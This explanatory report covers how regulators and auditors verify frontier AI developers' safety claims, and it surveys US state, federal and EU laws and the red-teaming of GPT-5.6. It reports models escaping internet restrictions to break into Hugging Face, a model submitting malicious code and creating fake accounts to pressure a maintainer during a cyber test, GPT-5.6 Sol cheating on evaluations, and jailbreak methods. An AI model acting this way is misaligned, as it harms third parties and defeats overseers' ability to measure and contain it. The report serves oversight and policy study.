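# How regulators can verify AI developers' compliance: red-teaming, training-data review and embedded inspectors

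## What does a regulator of AI need to verify, and who does the verifying?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They make promises about their models and their own conduct, some in voluntary safety policies and some because the law requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of such companies, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. A regulator can do this itself or license private bodies to do it.

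Either kind of verifier has three main methods. Red-teaming means trying to make a model, or the protections around it, fail. Training-data review means examining the text, images, human feedback and practice tasks a model learned from. The third method is to place people inside the company. Embedded assessors come from an outside private body and have access close to an employee's, while embedded officials are government employees with legal powers. All three methods go further than document review, in which the verifier only reads a developer's reports and policies.

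### One claim, three kinds of evidence

A developer may claim that its safeguards stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar claim, arguing that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet the standard in its own safety policy. Those protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to figures from a later Anthropic risk report.

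A red-teamer who attacked the public product during those eleven months would have learned how well the filter resisted attack there, but nothing about the feedback platforms unless Anthropic had given the tester an account on one. Because human feedback is training material, a data reviewer might have had the exchanges from those platforms and could have searched them for conversations that a working filter would have blocked. The reviewer could also have checked how much detailed pathogen research the model had learned from, but would have learned little about how the filter copes with a skilled attacker. An on-site inspector who thought to ask could have had an engineer list every route by which people reach the model, then checked which routes pass through the classifier. Anthropic's employees had at least as much access as any inspector would have, yet the gap stayed open for eleven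 months.

### How a model is made, and where a verifier can look

A developer begins by collecting data, mostly text and images. A training program then adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the network predicts the data well. Nobody writes the resulting software line by line, so nobody can check it by reading it. The developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. After this, the developer trains the model further, using people's ratings of its answers and its scores on practice tasks.

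Training-data review covers these stages, but it can predict only a limited amount about a model's behaviour because the path from data to behaviour is poorly understood. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained further on examples of insecure computer code. In unrelated conversations, the model began to advise hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A reviewer who had found only insecure code in the data would have had little reason to expect this advice.

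Next the developer adds safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, to any refusals it has trained into the model. Most outside testing happens around this point. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third parties have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. After release, the developer may connect a new tool, loosen a filter's threshold or route some users to a different model. Any of these changes can alter the risk even though the tested checkpoint stays the same.

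Developers also use models internally for research and operations, including unreleased ones. Red-teamers who test only the public product never see this use, and embedded assessors have the most to offer here. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The weakness was in OpenAI's containment and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues base much of their case for on-site assessment on such incidents.

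### Five kinds of compliance claim

Brundage and colleagues sort the subject by risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Sorting by what the developer claims is more useful for choosing a verification method, because the claim determines what evidence could disprove it.

| What the claim is about | Example | What would show it to be false |
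|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The model gives a would-be bioweapon maker no more help than existing non-AI tools do | Testers obtain help from the model that those tools do not give |
| Whether safeguards hold | The model refuses at least 95% of a set of dangerous questions | Attackers get answers, or the filter leaves some traffic unscreened |
| What went into training | The developer used only lawfully obtained data | Records or samples reveal other sources |
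| How the company behaves | Staff monitor the developer's internal AI agents and follow up warnings | Logs and interviews reveal agents without monitoring, or warnings that nobody read |
| Whether reports are true | The developer has told the regulator of every large training run | Computing records reveal a run that the report omits |

One sentence in a company policy can contain several of these claims. "Our safeguards prevent weapons misuse" is a claim about safeguards, but it also assumes something about conduct, that staff have switched the safeguards on everywhere. Claims about capability are hard to confirm because they are usually negative. A tester can disprove one by extracting dangerous help from the model, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it, because the tester may have lacked skill, time or the right version of the model.

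Verifying a company's reports raises what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Checking that a listed training run used the stated amount of computing power is fairly direct, but establishing that the list omits nothing requires knowing everything the company does with its computers.

### What the verifier can see

With black-box access, a verifier can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the verifier examine the weights, the architecture and other internal workings; Brundage and colleagues also include the training data. Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the model's written reasoning or a sample of internal logs.

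Hadfield illustrates the limits of black-box access with the example of a chatbot that might encourage self-harm. An auditor can send it test messages and record the replies, but cannot tell how often real users send such messages, which training or filtering steps produced the replies, whether the developer altered the model afterwards, or which of several models answered.

White-box access to a model, even with a full copy of the weights, does not reveal how the company operates, such as who reads the monitoring alerts. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask for access to internal infrastructure, staff and documents.

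Deeper access costs more, and Brundage and colleagues match it to the confidence the public wants, using four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of a few weeks, mostly through an API with some non-public information. The second takes months and adds gray-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The third is a multi-year engagement with white-box access, and the fourth is continuous verification meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Audits at the lower two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which matters a lot when the audit has to verify that a report is true.

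### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can raise a false alarm, which means reporting a violation when the developer complied, or miss a violation, which means clearing a developer that broke the rule. A method's detection probability is the chance that it finds a violation when one exists.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that a Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and sets the minimum refusal rate at 95 percent. If a tester drew 500 questions at random from all the dangerous questions that people might ask, a model with a true refusal rate of 94 percent would break the rule but still pass about one time in five by chance. A model with a true rate of 96 percent would comply but fail about one time in nine. Asking more questions reduces both errors, while raising the pass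 mark reduces missed violations but increases false alarms.

Testers can reduce sampling error with a larger sample, but that doesn't help if they have examined the wrong object, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor treats the flagship product as representative while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms fit that description well. A larger sample also doesn't help if the product behaves differently under test. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, cite the carmakers whose software detected an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it.

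The two errors also do unequal damage. A false alarm may delay a product or do some harm to a company's reputation, and the company has a strong reason to contest it. The company won't contest a missed violation, and customers and officials then rely on the clean result.

### Compliance is not the same as safety

A developer can keep all its promises and still be dangerous if it promised too little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers whether a company adheres to its own safety framework, and leaves the framework's adequacy to a different kind of review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors also to measure companies against law and good industry practice, because confirming a company's claim is worth very little if the company claims only that it thought about safety before release.

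That widens the auditor's task but doesn't settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. Red-team results can't determine whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm is tolerable, because that depends on what people stand to gain and lose. In a democracy, there is a strong case for leaving that decision to institutions that voters can hold to account.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield designed a scheme around this division of labour and first released it in December 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield also had ties to it. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, and now helps to run it. These ties are relevant when weighing their case for private oversight.

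Under the scheme, government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its approach achieves the outcome. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator turns the outcome into specific requirements, checks that its customers meet them and, where government authorises it, collects fines. Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because government holds them all to the same outcome and can suspend or revoke their licences. They still have a motive to be lenient because developers pay them, and Clark and Hadfield acknowledged the danger of collusion from the start.

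Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, presented the scheme as a way to fix two deficits. The technical deficit is the lack of knowledge needed to turn a public aim into a workable requirement. Drug regulators can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run a trial. Red-teaming, Hadfield writes, is still "largely ad hoc", so governments have been unable to specify how to conduct it or what result is good enough. In a regulatory market, private firms would work that out for pay.

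The democratic deficit arises when governments hand the whole problem to industry because they know too little to handle it themselves. Developers and private standards bodies then decide how much risk the public will bear. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by summer 2022, and the licence barred them from sharing the texts. Under their scheme, government would take back the decision about how much risk is acceptable, and private organisations would choose only the methods.

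The scheme deliberately leaves the choice of method open. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes panels of people, like juries, to judge test cases. One country licenses all seven. A second country distrusts the panels and licenses the other six. A third doubts that controls on data can secure fair results, so it licenses only the four that examine the system's output.

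Licensing private regulators by their results works best where a government can observe those results. Car accidents are common enough that a government can tell from the figures when a private regulator's customers crash too often. It can't license companies that test models for bioweapon risk by waiting to see whose customers' models contribute to an attack. In Hadfield and Clark's example for that risk, a panel of experts would license a red-teaming company if its work "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attacks, and the panel would also decide what counts as high confidence. In practice the panel would be judging methods, so for rare and catastrophic harms the regulator still needs evidence about which method works.

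Private regulators may also have too few AI companies to compete for. Clark and Hadfield suggested that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But they conceded that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given type of AI, and the number building frontier AI is not much higher.

Other proposals keep private verifiers but organise them differently. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a self-regulatory body under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers. Google published its own version in June 2026. Hadfield objects to the FINRA model because brokers have only one such body, so it lacks the competition she counts on to improve methods. Fathom, a group that promotes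 "independent verification organizations", stays closer to the original idea. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop where Hadfield gave the keynote.

For now, developers largely choose their own outside testers and agree the terms in private contracts, which gives them considerable influence over what the testers examine, when, and what they publish. In April 2024, 33 experts met in Toronto to plan a working regulatory market. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* lists the gaps they identified, starting with the government's need for clearer public goals for safe AI and more technical expertise among officials. A licensing system, insurance and pilot projects were also still needed. Although this work is unfinished, Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire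 an independent auditor every year.

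## What may regulators and verifiers demand under current law?

As of December 2026, officials in the United States and the European Union can enforce rules on frontier models under two laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties from a developer that fails to publish or follow a safety framework, or fails to make required reports. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. Under an Illinois law, large developers need not hire their first auditor until 1 January 2028.

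New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the rest of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, California passed two laws on private verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405, but officials have not yet written the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license verifiers nationally. Six companies have also made a non-binding agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors.

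| Measure and status | Who checks | What they may see | How often | Who gets the result | Penalty | Does it name a method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | State officials | The developer's own reports | At each release; every three months for internal use | The public and the state | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials | The developer's own reports | Much as in California | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
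| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | All necessary materials | Yearly | The developer; others get a redacted copy | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only general auditing standards |
| California SB 813, rules due May 2027 | A designated verifier, if a developer hires one | Whatever the contract allows | No set interval | No rule | The verifier can lose its designation | The verifier proposes its own |
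| FRONTIER Act, a bill | A licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | At least every six months | The government and the developer together | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The verifier proposes, the government approves |
| White House accord, voluntary | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the company agrees to | First auditors due by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's board | None | Control standards due in January |
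| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and source code | When the office has grounds | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, adversarial testing |

### Reports without inspections

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, they must also publish their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this disclosure requirement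 by stating that.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law itself gives the office no right to examine the models or logs behind that summary, or to question the staff involved. Officials can compare a company's statements with one another and with what employees disclose under the law's whistleblower protections.

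Incident reports have a similar weakness. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

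In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Developers hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, and government bodies then check their claims. How much officials can check depends partly on California's early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be. If a framework promises only to "consider" outside testing, officials have almost nothing to check. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its outside evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

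New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's SB 53. It allows higher penalties for repeat violations but lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law firm Cooley notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its reporting duties resemble those of California and New York, and its main addition is an audit. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer complied, recommends improvements and assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry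 it out. The developer must give the auditor all necessary materials, and the auditor must accept the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

This kind of audit can show whether a company did what it promised. If a framework commits the company to test each model for bioweapon risk before release, the auditor can look for the test records, interview the people who ran the tests and check the dates. But neither DLA Piper nor Cooley lists a duty for the auditor to repeat the tests, so an auditor could confirm that a weak test took place on schedule and report compliance.

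The developer receives the report, redacts it, and sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It must also publish a redacted copy with a summary. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

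The audited company therefore decides, at least at first, which findings the state can read. If an auditor found that a bioweapons filter was off on one channel, the company could plausibly black out that finding on public safety grounds, since publishing it would point attackers to the gap. That is a good reason to keep the finding from the public, but not from the attorney general.

Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Companies that heed this warning have an incentive to redact heavily and to promise less in their frameworks. The penalties are unlikely to outweigh that incentive, because the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

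### California's verifiers have no guaranteed customers

California has set up a system of verifiers but does not require anyone to use it. CalMatters' text of *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges the applicant's expertise and independence. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

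The law expressly says that developers do not have to engage an IVO. It also gives IVOs no right of access, so an IVO would see only what its contract with the developer allowed. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but it need not report what it found at any company.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have let a developer sued over injury or property damage defeat the claim by showing that its model was certified. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. In the version that passed, an audit is only relevant evidence. Developers therefore have much less reason to volunteer for one, though they may still want it to reassure customers or insurers.

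CalMatters' text of *AB 1405* (2026) provides for a public registry of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company and has no duty to send it to the state. The report must disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, so a reader can tell when the company withheld something important. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

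Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, brought the SB 813 rules forward to 1 May 2027 and the registry to 1 December 2027. It did not move the date of the ban on unregistered audits. Newsom also asked officials whether the state could require large developers to embed IVOs in their labs for periodic audits, and whether IVOs should verify the companies' risk reports and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

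The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The four named expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

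On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. According to her office, developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would have to accept "embedded evaluators" assigned by the state. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which critics see as a threat to the auditor's independence. AB 1 would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about one.

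The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's, according to Mowshowitz (2026), whose commentary *RTFB* endorses it. The California Department of Justice co-sponsors the bill, which improves its prospects, but the legislature has only begun to consider it and may change the details.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its SB 384 directs state officials to study the feasibility and likely impact of an IVO system, as DLA Piper reports.

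### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The 22 July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give verifiers far more power than any enacted state law. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill has two tiers of outside checking. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to commission a yearly audit of compliance with their own framework, much as in Illinois. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use of models.

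The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Congress would formally decide how much risk is acceptable, as Clark and Hadfield wanted government to do, but in such general terms that each verifier would have to decide how much benefit justifies a given level of catastrophic risk. The Department of Commerce would have some control, because it would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each verifier's plan before granting a licence.

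An IVO could demand "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information it reasonably needed. It would have to disclose any material limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send reports to the department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not edit the government's copy. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The department could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings.

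A developer that blocked access for a year could owe $365 million for a single violation, but ignoring the verifier's recommendations would cost it less. Within 14 days of a report, the developer would have to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Later regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those regulations are strong, a developer could leave a known weakness unfixed and pay nothing under this part of the bill, as long as it described its response honestly and the danger fell short of an emergency.

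The bill would let applicants for an IVO licence propose their own methods rather than prescribe red-teaming or any other test. The department would have to revoke a licence if technical change made those methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so losing its licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

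Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a different federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI-model development for three years. It is a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. If Congress enacted it in 2027, the Illinois audit requirement might not take effect on schedule.

Meanwhile, the White House has relied on promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company adopts internal controls and has an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and a committee of the company's own board then evaluates the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to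 'self-police' AI development*).

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. Its text leaves open whether Congress should later write the same steps into law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, they would hire the auditors before settling the standards for the controls to be audited.

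### European officials can test the model themselves

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developers do this testing themselves, but officials have the power to check it.

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the technical documentation that a developer must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers where training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, in more detail than the training-content summary that developers must publish. It does not include the data itself, although the Commission could argue that it needs samples to check the description. In the United States, the verification provisions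 of SB 813, AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act do not mention training data.

Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the office. The office may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The wording is broad enough to support white-box testing if an API proves inadequate.

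A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

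Article 92 does not provide for routine testing of every model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, comes closer. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. If qualified evaluators remain scarce, developers could rely on the second exception often.

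### Frameworks, models and a place inside the company

Most of the American measures hold a company to its own promises. Auditors will check whether developers keep them in Illinois, and would do so under the FRONTIER Act's lower tier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make it unlawful for a developer to break its framework, but don't provide for anyone to check. Under all of these measures, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Legislators have tried to limit this by listing what a framework must contain, but the lists mostly specify topics, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer still chooses the thresholds. The main exception is the FRONTIER Act's upper tier, under which the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough.

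Only the EU currently gives officials an express right to test a frontier model even if the developer objects. Tests of the public model would still have missed Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms, but the Commission could have asked under Article 91 for a list of every channel and its safeguards. An auditor with the access that Illinois will require could also have found that these platforms were unfiltered, provided that Anthropic promised in its framework to screen them.

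No law in force entitles officials or private verifiers to a continuous presence inside an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the access they need for ongoing monitoring, without requiring developers to host them on site. AB 1 would require embedded evaluators in California. Developers that host outside assessors today do so voluntarily and can end the arrangement.

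## What can red-teaming show?

The EU's AI Act requires red-teaming of models with systemic risk but does not specify the steps. The best guide is the testing that developers already arrange with outsiders before releasing a model. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this testing, although doubts remain about the science and the testers' independence.

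GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, is one of the better documented cases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers attacks by OpenAI's own staff, four private red-teaming organisations and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do without help, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, and published its own account.

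### Agreeing the terms

A red-teaming exercise starts with a claim that a test could disprove. "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague, but OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6 comes closer. The company concedes that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. It aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A regulator would still have to decide how many hours count as considerable and whose hours to count.

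Next the tester defines the attacker and the harm. For biology, OpenAI worries mainly about a novice who wants to make a known weapon, and also about an expert who wants to make or modify one. For cyberattacks, the targets it names are industrial control systems, widely used software through which an attack could spread by itself, and the international banking system.

These choices affect whether the safeguards pass the test. OpenAI is less concerned about a jailbreak that works for only one hacking task, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model and the attacker has to get past the safeguards each time. A regulator who thought one useful answer could be enough for a serious attack would count the same jailbreak as a failure.

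The tester also needs to set the level of access and effort in advance. AISI could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges conversations with GPT-5.6, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The private organisations had a similar view through a special version of the API and worked for more than a month from 3 June. This access, which real attackers don't have, probably shortens the search a great deal, so the hours a tester needs understate the hours an outsider would need. If a tester with this access finds nothing, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from an outsider.

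Finally, the tester has to keep the exercise from hurting anyone. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle on a simulated network. The company's cyber safeguards were off, and the model had a live internet connection because a real attacker would have one. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

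Nobody was harmed, but AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A regulator running such tests itself would need the same protections and the staff to maintain them.

### Measuring what the model can do

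Claims about capability and claims about safeguards need separate tests. If a model with its safeguards on gives a tester no help with a weapon, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Capability testers therefore ask for a version with the safeguards off. METR (2026) had API access to the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

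The tester then tries to draw out the model's full ability by giving it suitable tools, plenty of computing time and repeated attempts. Specialists call this elicitation. Repeated attempts matter because a model may succeed only some of the time. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and GPT-5.5, the previous model, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. A tester who ran it once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Even with ten attempts, a model that succeeds one time in five on average would fail all ten about one time in nine.

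GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same simulation in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished another simulation, which had more security measures, though it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it already had access to the network and someone directed it to attack. AISI also warned that its simulations are smaller and simpler than real networks.

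Scoring can be the hardest step. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of a task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

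METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. A regulator ruling on a capability threshold would have had very little evidence from the test itself. METR also cautioned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions that rested on confidential information.

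Cheating also occurs outside METR's tasks. In its hacking tests, AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12 percent of samples. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

### Attacking the safeguards

This part of the exercise tests the model with its safeguards back on. The private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6 looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. An attack counted only if it produced forbidden output on several test requests, under a written scoring guide. The most promising attacks were then tested on longer hacking tasks, because a jailbreak is of little use to a criminal if it also makes the model worse at hacking.

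OpenAI ran its own automated search for such attacks, using as much computing as one A100 chip would do in about eighty years. The best attack it found hardly affected the model's skill. With the blocking systems off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the attack and 83.6 percent without it. With the blocking systems on, the attack at first succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and ran the same attack again, it succeeded on none of them.

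That retest showed only that the fix worked against one attack. AISI's test was harder because its staff kept looking for new attacks as OpenAI improved the system. They found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had found before launch. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

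Whether GPT-5.6 passed depends on the claim being tested. AISI repeatedly disproved any claim that the safeguards could stop a skilled, well-informed attacker. It did not quite disprove OpenAI's actual claim about time and effort, because an attacker without AISI's view of the safeguards might need far longer than a few hours. No law had set how many hours the safeguards must withstand an attack, so OpenAI decided for itself that they were sufficient.

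Testers can at least track how long it takes to jailbreak successive models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

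Hours of human work will become a worse measure as attackers automate the search for attacks. OpenAI has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that discovers new strategies through practice and improves with more computing power. A regulator would have to state the attacker's computing budget as well as the hours.

### What 300 clean trials prove

One reproducible jailbreak disproves a claim that none exists, but a clean result is much harder to interpret. If a model refuses all 300 dangerous requests that a tester sends, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

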